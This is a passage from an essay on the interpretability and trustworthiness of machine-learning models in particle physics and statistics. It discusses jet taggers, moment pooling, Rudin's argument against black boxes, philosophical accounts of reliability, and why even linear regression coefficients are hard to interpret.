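Thaler thought that people often want interpretability because they have specified their task imperfectly. Gambhir illustrated this with jets. When a collision throws out a quark or a gluon, the particles that make up protons, it can't travel far alone and turns into a narrow spray of other particles called a jet. Physicists train classifiers called taggers to tell whether a quark or a gluon started a jet. They often measure a tagger's performance by its AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that it gives a randomly chosen quark jet a higher score than a randomly chosen gluon jet. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

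In a dialogue invented by Gambhir, a customer asks for a good tagger, defining "good" as a high AUC on jets from Pythia, a widely used simulator. The other speaker offers a look-up table for all of Pythia, with an AUC of 1.00. The customer objects that the tagger should also work on real data, then admits wanting it only to measure the force that binds quarks together. Gambhir advises optimising the precision of that measurement instead. Gambhir and colleagues add that much of the apparent gain from better taggers disappears in the final measurement.

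The moderate view is close to Kuusela's on this point. If people could always write a loss that captured what they wanted, they would have less reason to look inside the network. But some goals are hard to express as a loss. A physicist may want a tagger to ignore whatever Pythia gets wrong, but can't specify this precisely without knowing what that is.

### When to care, and when not to

Gambhir and colleagues think only some networks need a high degree of interpretability. They give it low priority when the function to be learned is too complicated for any simple form, when the only aim is a high benchmark score, or when the network is a surrogate, a fast substitute for a calculation that scientists already have, such as a slow simulation. They consider it important when people need to trust a model, want to connect it with existing knowledge, or need it to run quickly. At the Large Hadron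 Collider, for example, physicists replace elaborate taggers with simpler ones in the trigger, the system that decides almost instantly which collisions to record.

They classify many uses of networks in simulation-based inference as surrogates. They also remark that precisely measuring the strength of the strong force, which binds quarks, would need an explainable model but not an interpretable one. Kuusela's examples are mostly of this type, so the practical disagreement about them is smaller than one would expect from the claim that trust requires interpretability.

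They do insist that someone examine even a surrogate in regimes where the physics is known, and establish where it works and where it fails. They describe this probing as a way of gaining some interpretability. If interpretability is that broad, requiring people to understand a model before trusting it is close to requiring them to test it thoroughly, which Kuusela's argument doesn't rule out. They also conjecture that any model with predictive value must have something explainable or partly interpretable about it. If that is true, the moderate view can hardly be wrong, but it gives little guidance on how much understanding is enough.

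More practically, Gambhir and colleagues demand an intervention plan. Before interpreting a network, scientists should decide which findings would make them trust it more or less, and which would lead them to change or discard it. Suppose a program searches for a short formula that fits gravitational data, and finds that the potential energy is −GMm/r + α/r³. A physicist who knew only Newton's theory could blame the program's measure of simplicity, lose trust in the result, or conclude that Newton's theory was incomplete. General relativity does add a term of this form for an orbiting planet, so the last conclusion could have been right, but the formula alone doesn't show which response is correct. A physicist who chooses after seeing the result can justify any of the three. Gambhir and colleagues compare deciding in advance to blinding, the practice of fixing an analysis before looking at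 its outcome.

One of Gambhir's own examples shows how easily this can go wrong. Vent, Winterhalder and Plehn studied a network that identifies jets started by top quarks, and the number of particles in the jet ranked surprisingly low by Shapley value. After the inputs were decorrelated, the ranking agreed with intuition, and Gambhir concluded on a slide that the model deserved more trust. Rechecking was reasonable because correlated inputs can distort such rankings, but people who recheck only surprising results will confirm their expectations too often.

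The demand for a plan also gives some people a reason not to interpret a network. Gambhir and colleagues write that if no decision would follow from an interpretation, one should question whether it was needed. A physicist who would report the same likelihood ratio whatever features the network used does not need to know what those features are.

### A network designed to be read

Thaler recommended what he called "active interpretability", which means controlling the architecture and the training instead of analysing a finished network. The energy flow network is an example. Its output for a jet is

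F(z₁Φ(x₁) + z₂Φ(x₂) + …),

with one term for each particle. Here x is the particle's position relative to the centre of the jet, and z is its share of the jet's energy. Φ is a small network that turns each position into one or more numbers, and F is a second network that turns the weighted sums of these numbers into the final output.

This form guarantees two properties before any training. A particle with almost no energy has almost no effect on the sums. If a particle with 40% of the energy splits into two with 25% and 15% that travel in the same direction, the sums stay the same, because 0.25Φ + 0.15Φ = 0.4Φ. These guarantees matter because physicists worry that a classifier may pick up on how a simulator handles soft particles. They limit how much any single soft particle can contribute, but the output can still depend on the simulator.

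Φ usually has to produce many numbers for each particle, which makes it hard to interpret. In *Moments of Clarity*, Gambhir, Osathapan and Thaler (2024) reduced how many it needs with a method called moment pooling. An ordinary energy flow network gives F only the energy-weighted average of Φ. Moment pooling also gives F the averages of Φ², Φ³ and so on. Suppose a jet has three particles with energy shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, for which Φ equals 1, 2 and 4. The average of Φ is 1.9, and the averages of its square, cube and fourth power are 4.9, 15.7 and 56.5. F therefore receives four numbers, although a person has only one function to examine.

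They trained these networks on a million quark and gluon jets from Pythia, without simulating a detector. A network with one function and four moments reached an AUC of 0.841, about the same as the 0.843 of an ordinary network with four separate functions. When they plotted the single function, it turned out to depend only on the distance r from the centre of the jet, and a short formula fitted it well:

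Φ(r) = c₁ + c₂ log(c₃ + r).

They then replaced Φ with this formula and trained a new F to go with it. The AUC was 0.821, though Gambhir later gave it as about 0.83 in his lecture. Finally, they replaced F with a formula as well, which left ten fitted numbers in total. The table includes the share of gluon jets that each tagger wrongly accepts when physicists set it to accept half the quark jets.

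| Tagger | Fitted numbers | AUC | Gluon jets accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen functions, four moments | 517,461 | 0.887 | 3.1% |
| Four functions, averages only | 31,745 | 0.843 | 4.1% |
| One function, four moments | 31,406 | 0.841 | 4.7% |
| Formula for Φ, network for F | 21,005 | 0.821 | 5.4% |
| Formulas for both Φ and F | 10 | 0.793 | 7.9% |

The version with a formula for Φ has an AUC 0.02 lower than the network it replaced, several times the variation between training runs, although Gambhir, Osathapan and Thaler describe it as performing equally well. That version is only half readable, because F still has about 21,000 weights. More elaborate formulas for F barely helped. The fully readable tagger lets through about two and a half times as many gluon jets as the best network they tested. The compression worked less well on jets from top quarks, and networks with just two functions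 instead of one were much harder to analyse.

The readable part did suggest some physics. The values of c₁ and c₂ varied a lot between training runs, as expected, because F can compensate for any shift or rescaling of Φ. The value of c₃ was always between 0.002 and 0.01, and it matters, because setting it to zero lowered the AUC to 0.799. It is also within a factor of ten of 0.001, roughly the scale at which the usual approximate calculations for the strong force stop working in such jets. The three physicists suggest that the network had learned about this breakdown. Few people could have extracted such a hypothesis from half a million weights. It may be worth the loss in accuracy to a physicist who wants to learn about jets, but probably not to one who only wants to sort them.

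### The case against black boxes in high-stakes decisions

Rudin (2018), a computer scientist at Duke University, took a stricter position in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She wanted models used for decisions about people, such as bail, parole and medical treatment, to be understandable from the start. She rejected the common alternative of training a black box and then fitting a second model to explain it.

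She first argues that interpretability often requires no loss of accuracy. When the inputs are already meaningful quantities, such as a person's age and number of past offences, she finds little difference in accuracy between simple and complicated methods. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results led to much larger improvements, because it helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data were produced.

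Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. It takes in more than 130 factors. Rudin compared it with a machine-learned list of three rules, which predicts an arrest within two years if the person is

- male and aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or
- of any age with more than three priors.

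On data from Broward County, Florida, the two were about equally accurate. The long questionnaire also makes mistakes more likely. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of 130-entry questionnaires will contain at least one error.

Rudin's second argument is that an explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, since a perfectly faithful one would be equal to the original model and could replace it. Journalists at ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that used race, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. Rudin replied that COMPAS may depend on race only through race's correlation with age and criminal history. Two models can make nearly the same predictions from different inputs. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) repeats the objection, saying that such explanations come from a separate mechanism with "no formal connection to the original model".

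Her policy conclusion is modest. She suggests that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. It is hard to see what a court would gain from a black box that performs no better than an interpretable model. A weaker proposal would only require organisations that introduce black boxes to report the accuracy of interpretable alternatives.

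Her examples support the case against complicated neural networks less directly. COMPAS is not a machine-learning model, and Rudin notes that it would probably be interpretable if its owner published it. In another of her examples, Zech and colleagues found that a network for reading X-rays was using the word "portable" on the image, which indicates the type of equipment, not the patient's health. Rudin comments that an interpretable model, or even a black box with an explanation, would have revealed this, and her comment counts in favour of the explanations she rejects.

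It is also unclear how far her first argument extends to physics. The raw data for a jet are a list of particles rather than a few meaningful quantities, and in the moment-pooling experiments each step towards a readable tagger made it less accurate. Her objection to unfaithful explanations also applies to physics, but physicists can sometimes answer it. For example, Gambhir, Osathapan and Thaler replaced Φ in the tagger with their formula and measured what was lost.

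The stakes also differ. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) argues that even one false positive or false negative may be too many in a high-stakes decision, whereas a physicist can accept many misclassified jets as long as their rate is known. Rudin's other main reason for wanting interpretability is that it helps people find faults. This argument applies more easily to physics, since unnoticed errors in the data can ruin a measurement as well as a bail decision.

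### Whether tests can establish reliability

In *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, Luigi Scorzato gives a more general argument, which doesn't depend on the stakes. He starts from the fact that any estimate of error rests on assumptions. Statistical methods can deal with errors whose distribution is known, such as well-understood noise. They can't deal in the same way with errors that come from a wrong model, because estimating those errors requires an assumption about what the right model could be.

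Data alone can't supply these assumptions. Suppose measurements at x = 1, 2 and 3 gave the values 1, 2 and 3. A straight line through these points predicts 4 at x = 4. The curve y = x + c(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) passes through the same points for any c, but predicts 4 + 6c at x = 4, which can be any number. More measurements would rule out some curves but leave infinitely many others. Success on a test set doesn't solve the problem, because it is a guide to future data only if they resemble the test data. Scorzato points out that Newton's laws passed tests for more than two centuries before anyone found that they do not always hold.

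Scorzato admits that this applies to every scientific model. He thinks the problem is worse for networks because of what he calls epistemic complexity, roughly the length of the shortest complete statement of a model's assumptions. Any statement could be made short by inventing a one-letter name for the whole theory, so he requires the statement to include a set of measurable quantities from which its other terms can be defined. A traditional theory covers many phenomena with few assumptions. With a deep network, nobody knows which details of the training affect the result, so he counts all the starting weights and training data among its assumptions. No one can review such a list, and he concludes that people assessing the network's reliability therefore struggle even to say what they are assessing.

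The first half of the argument is sound, but it shows only that tests need assumptions, not that those assumptions must include an understanding of the network's features. Scorzato himself makes an exception where people can check a model's outputs independently. For example, when a network proposes candidate drugs and a laboratory then tests them, the results are reliable because of the laboratory tests, and the network only speeds up the search.

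Scorzato's treatment of simpler models suggests a further exception. In logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of inputs, he doesn't count the coefficients as assumptions, because the maximum-likelihood principle determines them uniquely. Kuusela argues that the loss and the simulator determine a network's function in much the same way. If training reliably came close to that function, the starting weights would no longer matter, and a short statement of the assumptions would be enough. Scorzato allows for this and says that even rough rules would do if they were accurate in practice, but he thinks researchers haven't found such rules for deep networks in general. A physicist estimating a known likelihood ratio can at least test directly whether training comes close to the right function, by training several networks from different starting points and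 comparing them with one another and with known answers.

### A good record as a reason for trust

Philosophers faced a similar problem with computer simulations before they turned to neural networks. A large simulation goes through so many steps that nobody could check them all, which Paul Humphreys called essential epistemic opacity. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, argue that scientists can still be justified in believing the results. Their position, computational reliabilism, builds on Alvin Goldman's idea that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman gave the example of an espresso machine. Tomorrow's cup is more likely to be good if a reliable machine made today's good cup than if an unreliable one made it by luck, and the drinker doesn't need to know how the machine works.

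A few past successes are not enough. Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

- Verification and validation. Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares the results with measurements.
- Robustness analysis, which looks for results that several different models share. In one of their examples, researchers ran two very differently built simulations of an epidemic in Italy and compared the outcomes.
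- The history of successful and unsuccessful uses of similar methods.
- Expert judgement, which they consider weak on its own.

They also require scientists to have reasons for trusting these sources. A simulation that uses random numbers is only as reliable as the program that generates them, so someone has to check that program too. The result is a chain of justifications, and they acknowledge that they cannot say where it ends.

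Physicists already rely on this kind of reasoning when they use simulated collisions, since hardly anyone understands every part of the simulator. It would be inconsistent to accept an opaque simulator because of its record and reject a network only because it is opaque. The network still needs a record of its own, and the four sources suggest how to build one. For a likelihood-ratio network, verification would mean checking its output in cases where the ratio is known, and validation would mean comparing its predictions with real collisions that physicists have identified in some other way.

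The weak point is the inference from past cases to the next one. Durán and Formanek say that a process that was reliable in one situation is very likely to be reliable in a similar one, other things being equal. The physicists worry about whether real collisions are similar enough to simulated ones, and a record made up entirely of simulated collisions can't show whether they are. Like Scorzato, Durán and Formanek think that a record needs outside support, but they would accept support from experts, rival models and measurements, even if nobody understood the network.

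### From the network to the world

Durán extended his account to machine learning in 2023, and Oh (2024) used it in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* to answer critics such as Rudin. Oh accepts that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, but points out that scientists routinely learn from simplified descriptions. An approximate explanation can lead to new hypotheses about nature if its users acknowledge its limits and test what it suggests. He also draws on the philosopher Emily Sullivan, who argues that the evidence connecting a model with the world matters most, and that people don't need to know everything about how the model works.

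Oh's defence generously assumes that the model approximates the phenomenon well and that properly validated explanation methods can yield insights scientists can test. Critics dispute the second assumption in particular, so the defence makes a stronger case that good explanations would be valuable than that scientists have them.

Oh has since narrowed the claim. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, consider the best case, in which a model predicts perfectly and an explanation describes the model perfectly. Scientists show that the model is reliable by comparing its predictions with what happens in the world, and that the explanation is faithful by comparing it with the model. Neither test compares how the model works with how the phenomenon works. Ancient astronomers predicted the positions of planets quite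 well with circles moving on other circles, but a perfect description of those circles would have taught nobody about gravity.

Oh and Jin conclude that a reliable model and a faithful explanation can together suggest how a phenomenon might work. To show how it does work, scientists need evidence from elsewhere, such as independent theory or experiments on the phenomenon itself. A more detailed description of the network's internal mechanism doesn't help, because it is still a description of the network. For prediction, however, they agree with the reliabilists that people can be justified in believing a model's output without knowing why it is right.

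The physics examples fit this distinction. A physicist who wants a likelihood ratio needs a correct number, and can rely on a network with a good record on relevant cases. Someone who uses c₃ to draw conclusions about the strong force is making a claim about nature. The formula for Φ closely describes what one network learned from Pythia's jets, and the rough agreement between c₃ and a scale already known from theory makes the physical interpretation more plausible. To confirm it, physicists would have to derive the effect from the theory of the strong force or measure it in real jets.

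## The view that even linear regression is hard to interpret

Kuusela and Lipton both question the usual assumption that people can interpret a model if it is short enough to write down, as a jet tagger with ten fitted numbers is. Their example is linear regression, one of the simplest models in common use. Kuusela told the London audience that interpretability is "really hard even in classical linear regression". If he is right, a physicist who rejects a network because it is opaque may be holding it to a stricter standard than the older methods it replaces.

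Linear regression predicts an outcome by multiplying each input, called a predictor, by a number, called its coefficient, and adding up the results. Fitting the model means choosing the coefficients that minimise the average squared error. A coefficient can depend on which other predictors are in the model, which makes it hard to read as the effect of its own predictor. Lipton points out, for example, that the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes indicators such as old age.

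In a made-up example, vaccination halves everyone's risk of flu, from 20% to 10% among the old and from 4% to 2% among the young. The two groups are the same size, but 80% of the old and only 20% of the young get vaccinated. As a result, 8.4% of vaccinated people catch flu, against 7.2% of the unvaccinated, so in a regression on vaccination alone the coefficient on vaccination is +1.2 percentage points. If the regression also includes age group, the coefficient is −6 points. Both regressions minimise their loss correctly, and the arithmetic of both is easy to follow.

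### Two predictors that overlap

Kuusela's own illustration was the question of which predictors belong in a model. The answer, he said, can depend on the order in which one considers them and on whether one adds or removes them. Two predictors are enough to show the first effect. Suppose that each is standardised, meaning rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and so is the outcome. The predictors have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, and correlations of 0.6 and 0.5 with the outcome. (A correlation of 1 means that two quantities lie exactly on a rising line, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.)

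Statisticians often judge a predictor by the share of the outcome's variance that it explains. With one predictor this is the square of its correlation with the outcome. With both, the coefficients are

(0.6 − 0.8 × 0.5)/(1 − 0.8²) = 0.556 and (0.5 − 0.8 × 0.6)/(1 − 0.8²) = 0.056,

and the model explains 0.556 × 0.6 + 0.056 × 0.5 = 36.1% of the variance. How much of this belongs to each predictor depends on which one enters first.

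| Predictor | Variance explained if entered first | Variance added if entered last |
|---|---|---|
| First (correlation 0.6) | 36% | 11.1% |
| Second (correlation 0.5) | 25% | 0.1% |

The second predictor adds so little because it mostly repeats the first. Even with no information of its own, it would have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 with the outcome through its link with the first, and its actual correlation is only slightly higher. One could also average over the two orders, as Shapley values do, which gives the second predictor 12.6%. No calculation can show that any one of these figures is its true importance.

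Analysts often use a procedure to select predictors. Forward selection starts with an empty model and repeatedly adds the predictor that improves the fit most, until the improvement is too small. Backward selection starts with all the predictors and repeatedly removes the one whose removal worsens the fit least. Here both procedures keep the first predictor and discard the second. A reader who sees only the final equation might conclude that the second is unrelated to the outcome, although it explains a quarter of the variance on its own. The choice also depends on chance, because with normally distributed data and samples of 50 cases, the second predictor would have the higher correlation with the outcome in about one sample in eleven, and forward selection would then start with it.

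A coefficient is usually read as the change in the prediction when one predictor rises by a unit and the others stay fixed. Salih and Wang (2024) object in *Are Linear Regression Models White Box and Interpretable?* that real predictors often change together, so this rarely happens. The objection is more serious when the predictors are more strongly correlated. If two standardized predictors have a correlation of 0.8, people with the same value of the first still vary in the second, with a standard deviation of 0.6. At a correlation of 0.99 this falls to 0.14, and the coefficients depend on small differences between two nearly identical measurements.

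### A predictor with no signal in it

A predictor can also have a large coefficient when it has no relation to the outcome at all. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, imagined two sensors recording brain activity. The first picks up the signal of interest s plus a strong disturbance d, such as the heartbeat, so x₁ = s + d. The second picks up only the heartbeat, so x₂ = d. The outcome to be predicted is y = s. Subtracting the second reading from the first gives it exactly:

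y = x₁ − x₂.

The coefficients are 1 and −1, although the second sensor contains none of the signal and has zero correlation with the outcome. It improves the prediction by cancelling noise in the first sensor, and statisticians call such a predictor a suppressor. Someone who read the coefficients as a map of the brain would wrongly place the signal at both sensors. According to Haufe and colleagues, the nonzero coefficients show only that at least one of the sensors contains the signal.

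In Haufe and colleagues' second example, a linear model combines two sensors to tell two mental states apart. The first sensor's average reading differs between the states and the second's doesn't, but the noise in the two sensors is correlated. Alone, the first sensor has a correlation of 0.83 with the correct answer, and the second has 0.04, which is due to chance. The best linear combination reaches 0.92, and it gives the second sensor twice the weight of the first, even though the second carries no signal. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who relied on such weights could cut in the wrong place and miss the right one. They add that nonlinear models have the same problem.

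For linear models they propose a simple remedy. When a model has a single output, they compute the covariance of each input with that output, which measures how far the two vary together. In the heartbeat example the output is s, so the covariance is positive for the first sensor and zero for the second, as it should be. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* applied this correction to models that predict behaviour from the connections between brain regions. The correction shows where the signal appears, but not how the model makes its prediction. The model still uses the second sensor, despite its zero covariance, and would predict less well without it.

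Suppressors can also lead forward and backward selection to different models. Suppose that the heartbeat has nine times the variance of the signal, and that a third sensor records the signal plus independent noise with the same variance as the signal. An analyst wants each predictor to contribute at least 5 percentage points of explained variance. On their own, the three sensors explain 10%, 0% and 50%. Forward selection takes the third and then stops, because the first would add only 2.6 points and the second nothing. Backward selection starts with all three, which together predict the outcome perfectly. It drops the third without losing any explained variance and keeps the other two. The two final models have no predictor in common, and the forward model explains half as much variance as the backward model.

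Correlations are not always a better guide than coefficients. *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither* shows that suppression must occur whenever one of two related predictors has zero correlation with the outcome, and applies this to a well-known example in which half the patients die whether or not they receive a treatment. The death rate is 56% for one sex and 40% for the other, and the sex with the higher death rate is treated more often. Adding sex to the regression gives the treatment a nonzero coefficient. This coefficient may be a better guide to the treatment's effect than the zero correlation, whereas for the heartbeat sensor the zero correlation was the better guide to where the signal was. The algebra is the same in both examples, so choosing between the correlation and the coefficient requires knowledge of hearts, sensors and patients.

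### The Table 2 fallacy

Medical papers often describe their participants in a first table and list regression coefficients in a second. Westreich and Greenland (2013), in *The Table 2 Fallacy*, named a common mistake after this second table. Researchers include some predictors only to make the comparison fair for the predictor they are studying, but they or their readers then interpret every coefficient in the table as the same kind of effect.

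Their example is a study of whether HIV infection raises the risk of stroke. In the assumed causal diagram, age affects smoking, HIV infection and stroke. Smoking affects HIV infection and stroke, and HIV infection affects stroke. Because rates of both infection and stroke vary with age and smoking, a fair comparison must be between infected and uninfected people of the same age who smoke equally. A regression of stroke on HIV, smoking and age makes that comparison, and if the diagram and the form of the model are right, the HIV coefficient is the whole effect of infection on stroke.

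The smoking coefficient has a different meaning because the regression holds HIV status fixed, which leaves out any effect smoking has by making infection more likely. Suppose smoking causes five extra strokes per thousand people directly and one more through HIV. The table would show five, but a smoker deciding whether to quit would want to know about all six. The age coefficient leaves out effects that pass through smoking or HIV.

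If an unmeasured factor, such as stress, increases both smoking and the risk of stroke, the HIV coefficient is still correct, because stress is linked to infection only through smoking, which the regression already holds fixed. The smoking coefficient is wrong even as a direct effect, since it includes some of the harm done by stress. The age coefficient is wrong too. If people smoke more as they get older, then among people who smoke equally, the older ones will tend to be less stressed, because age already accounts for part of their smoking. The regression therefore compares older people with younger people who are more stressed, which makes age look less harmful than it is.

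One regression can therefore give a right answer about one predictor and wrong answers about the others, and the output doesn't show which is which. *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* attributes this to a single model applying the same adjustments to every variable, when each may need different ones. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a primer for stroke researchers, concludes that the coefficients of the adjustment variables aren't worth reporting. Westreich and Greenland are less strict. They suggest stating which coefficients are total effects and which are direct effects, and fitting separate models for any other variables whose total effects are of interest.

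Kuusela asked whether causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with such diagrams and with experiments, might provide the "ultimate tools for interpretability". The stroke example supports his suggestion, but it also shows that these tools need information that isn't in the model. Nobody could derive the arrows between age, smoking and HIV from the fitted coefficients. Nor could anyone derive them from a perfect account of how a network used the same three inputs to predict strokes.

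### Many equations for the same data

The number of possible regression equations grows very quickly with the number of candidate predictors. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, considered the search for the best five predictors out of 30, which has about 140,000 possible combinations. Many of these generally have a squared error within 1% of the lowest. He wrote out three such equations as an illustration. Only one predictor appears in more than one of them, with a coefficient of −0.6 in one equation and −13.2 in another. A scientist would draw a different conclusion from each equation about which predictors matter.

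Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same crime. He also noted that if an analyst cuts a model from 15 predictors to four, then changes the data slightly and repeats the selection, the procedure will quite possibly choose a different four. Rudin (2025) writes in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that, as a result, people who try to model how the data arose could not determine which model generated the data.

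The same thing happens with neural networks. Breiman trained a small network 100 times on simple data with three inputs, using new random starting weights each time. He found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error, each giving a different picture of the data.

This is a problem for anyone who wants to learn about nature from the form of a model, but not for someone who only wants the right function. With squared error, any loss beyond the unavoidable noise is the average squared distance from the conditional mean. Suppose that the noise contributes 1.00 and two networks both have a loss of 1.01. Each is typically 0.1 away from the conditional mean, so the two typically differ by at most 0.2, however different their weights are. If two regressions instead have losses of 2.00 and 2.02, each is typically about 1 away from the conditional mean, and they could be wrong in opposite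 directions and differ by about 2, even though their losses are within 1% of each other. Similar losses imply similar functions only when both are close to the lowest possible loss. Kuusela's argument therefore still holds when there are many solutions, provided that training gets close to the population minimiser.

### Slopes that change with the range of the data

A regression with a single predictor avoids all of these difficulties, but its slope can still be hard to interpret if the true relation is curved. Suppose that y = x² without noise, and three research groups each fit a straight line to data with x spread evenly over a different range. The first group covers 0 to 1 and finds a slope of 1. The second covers 1 to 2 and finds a slope of 3. The third covers −1 to 1 and finds a slope of 0, which it might report as no effect. The slopes differ only because the groups sampled different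 ranges of x.

Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014) show in *Models as Approximations, Part I* that, in general, the best-fitting coefficients depend on how the predictors are distributed unless the average outcome is a linear function of the predictors. Two studies with the same predictors, outcome and model can therefore produce different coefficients without an error in either. Buja and colleagues suggest this as one source of the differences between studies in meta-analyses. With one predictor, a plot would show that the ranges differ, but with ten, two studies could have the same range for each predictor and still differ in how the predictors combine, which published summaries may not show.

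When a model is wrong, its best-fitting parameters can depend on the distribution of the predictors. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) describes ignoring that distribution as "perilous" in this case, and *Models as Approximations II* (2016) extends the result beyond linear models. The second paper defines a model as well specified for a given relation if changing the distribution of the predictors doesn't change its best-fitting parameters, which it calls an ideal rather than a realistic expectation.

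Curvature also affects the standard errors. If the three groups each repeated the study with new random values of x, their slopes would vary even without any noise in y. The usual formula for the standard error treats this variation as ordinary noise, so it can be too small or too large. Buja and colleagues compared it with the sandwich estimator, the correction from White's work on misspecified models, using data about homelessness in 505 districts of Los Angeles. The coefficient for the share of industrial buildings was 0.905, which looks clearly different from zero with the usual standard error of 0.321 but not with the sandwich estimate of 0.592. For median income, the sandwich estimate was smaller than the usual standard error, at 0.108 compared with 0.187.

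A flexible network has an advantage here, because its population minimiser is the conditional mean at each x. With enough data, each group's network would learn the curve x² over that group's range, so the groups would agree wherever their ranges meet or overlap. No network would be reliable outside its own group's range. The straight line is easier to describe, but its slope and intercept depend on the x values sampled as well as on the law.

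### What a regression does make clear

Salih and Wang conclude from problems like these that people should treat simple and complex models equally when judging interpretability. Some of their reasons are weak. They write that a regression can't explain an individual case, such as why a bank rejected a particular mortgage application. But the score is a sum with one term for each input, so the bank can compare the applicant's terms with those of an average applicant and show where the difference comes from. Salih and Wang are right that rescaling the inputs removes the units from the coefficients, but multiplying or dividing by the known standard deviations restores the units.

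*ML interpretability* (Räz, 2024) makes a better case for the difference. A linear model is a flat surface over its inputs. Each coefficient determines how strongly its input counts, the contributions add up without affecting each other, and a given change in an input has the same effect everywhere. Someone who knows how the model behaves at one point therefore knows how it behaves at every other. In the example with two overlapping predictors, a case with values 1 and 2 gets a prediction of 0.556 + 2 × 0.056 = 0.67. The first coefficient shows that raising the first value by 1 would add 0.556, whereas nobody can say anything comparable about a large network from its weights.

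Räz accepts Lipton's point that linear models depend heavily on the choice of inputs, but he thinks this is a problem for using a model to understand the world, not for understanding the model itself. Lipton also argues that a linear model with enough inputs could be less transparent than a compact network, because nobody can take in thousands of coefficients at once. Räz replies that every kind of model gets harder to understand as it gains inputs. This is true, but a regression with ten thousand predictors is still hard to understand. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) adds that a linear model's weights describe it completely and faithfully, though they may mean little to a non-expert.

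Regression also has explicit assumptions and measures of uncertainty. The standard theory assumes a linear relation, independent errors and a constant error variance, and an analyst can check for violations of each. If the two overlapping predictors had been measured on 100 cases, the 95% confidence intervals for their coefficients would be about 0.29 to 0.82 and −0.21 to 0.32. The second interval shows that the data hardly determine what the second predictor adds. Such intervals would be of little use for a network's individual weights.

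These checks are less powerful than textbooks suggest. Breiman simulated data with seven predictors and a controlled amount of curvature, and standard tests did not reject a linear model until the curvature was extreme. People also skip the checks. He described a study of whether a university paid women less, in which a regression of salary on gender and 25 other variables gave a significant coefficient for gender. Others took this as strong evidence of discrimination, although no one had shown that the linear model fitted or that the data could answer the question. Listing a model's assumptions does not help people who ignore the list, but critics of that study knew which assumptions to challenge.

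Whether regression is easier to interpret than a network therefore depends on what someone wants to know. Regression makes it far easier to find out what function a model has learned, because the fitted equation is the function. With a network, the loss identifies the target function, but someone still has to check how closely the trained network matches it. Regression also shows exactly which inputs the fitted model uses, but not which inputs every good model would need, as Breiman's three equations illustrate. An input with a large coefficient may only cancel noise.

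The form of a regression gives it little advantage when we use its results to learn about the world. The causal diagram made the HIV coefficient meaningful, and a randomised experiment would have done so without a diagram. Lipton thinks linear models appear to have the better record in studies of nature but knows of no theoretical reason why they must. One practical reason may be that scientists have more experience finding faults in linear models.

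Kuusela's observation is therefore a good reply to people who hope to learn physics from a list of a network's important features, since regression doesn't reliably provide that either. It is a weaker reply to someone who wants to know how a model will behave on unusual inputs. Kuusela granted that simple regressions "at least feel less 'black boxy'" than complex networks, and this feeling is justified when the question is how the function behaves.

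### Additive models as a compromise

Kuusela suggested additive models as a middle way, and said that statisticians often recommend them as a good compromise between interpretability and flexibility. An additive model replaces each straight line in a regression with a curve:

y = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + error.

The curves are usually splines, which are short polynomial pieces joined smoothly. Räz describes a common way of fitting them directly to data. The program starts with a rough guess for each curve, then adjusts the first to fit whatever the others leave unexplained, then the second, and so on. It repeats this until the curves stop changing. Kuusela also raised the possibility of fitting such a model to the output of a trained network.

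An analyst can plot each curve separately and see, for example, that risk rises with age and then levels off. The effect of changing one input doesn't depend on the others, so the plots describe the whole function. An additive model also solves the problem of the three research groups, since each would find its own part of the curve x² instead of a different slope. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) classes both additive and linear models as "white box" models, though it says that correlated inputs complicate even a linear model.

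Correlated inputs can be worse for additive models than for linear ones. If two inputs are nearly identical, the data barely determine how a linear regression should divide a single number between their coefficients. An additive model has to divide an entire curve, and adding any smooth curve g to f₁ and subtracting it from f₂ leaves the predictions almost unchanged. If the true relation is x₁², the fit might attribute all of it to the first input, all of it to the second, or give both inputs large waves that cancel out. In practice, the software is set to favor smooth curves, which rules out the most extreme of these fits, but the plots then partly reflect that setting, even though the predictions may be excellent.

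The other limitation is that a sum of separate curves can't represent interactions, in which the effect of one input depends on another. Particle physics has many of them. When a heavy particle decays into two very light ones, physicists can reconstruct its mass m from their energies and the angle θ between them:

m² = 2E₁E₂(1 − cos θ).

This is a product, so an additive model of m² would fail. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so an additive model of log m² would work perfectly. Whether an additive model is adequate can therefore depend on how the outcome is expressed.

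A transformation like this doesn't help with the more common task of picking out events near a particular mass. If the angle is fixed and the right mass requires E₁E₂ = 1600, energies of 20 and 80 match in either order, while 20 and 20 is too low and 80 and 80 is too high. An additive classifier would give the two matching events a combined score of f₁(20) + f₂(80) + f₁(80) + f₂(20). The scores of the other two events add up to the same four terms, so the classifier can't score both matching events higher than both of the others, whatever the curves f₁ and f₂ look like.

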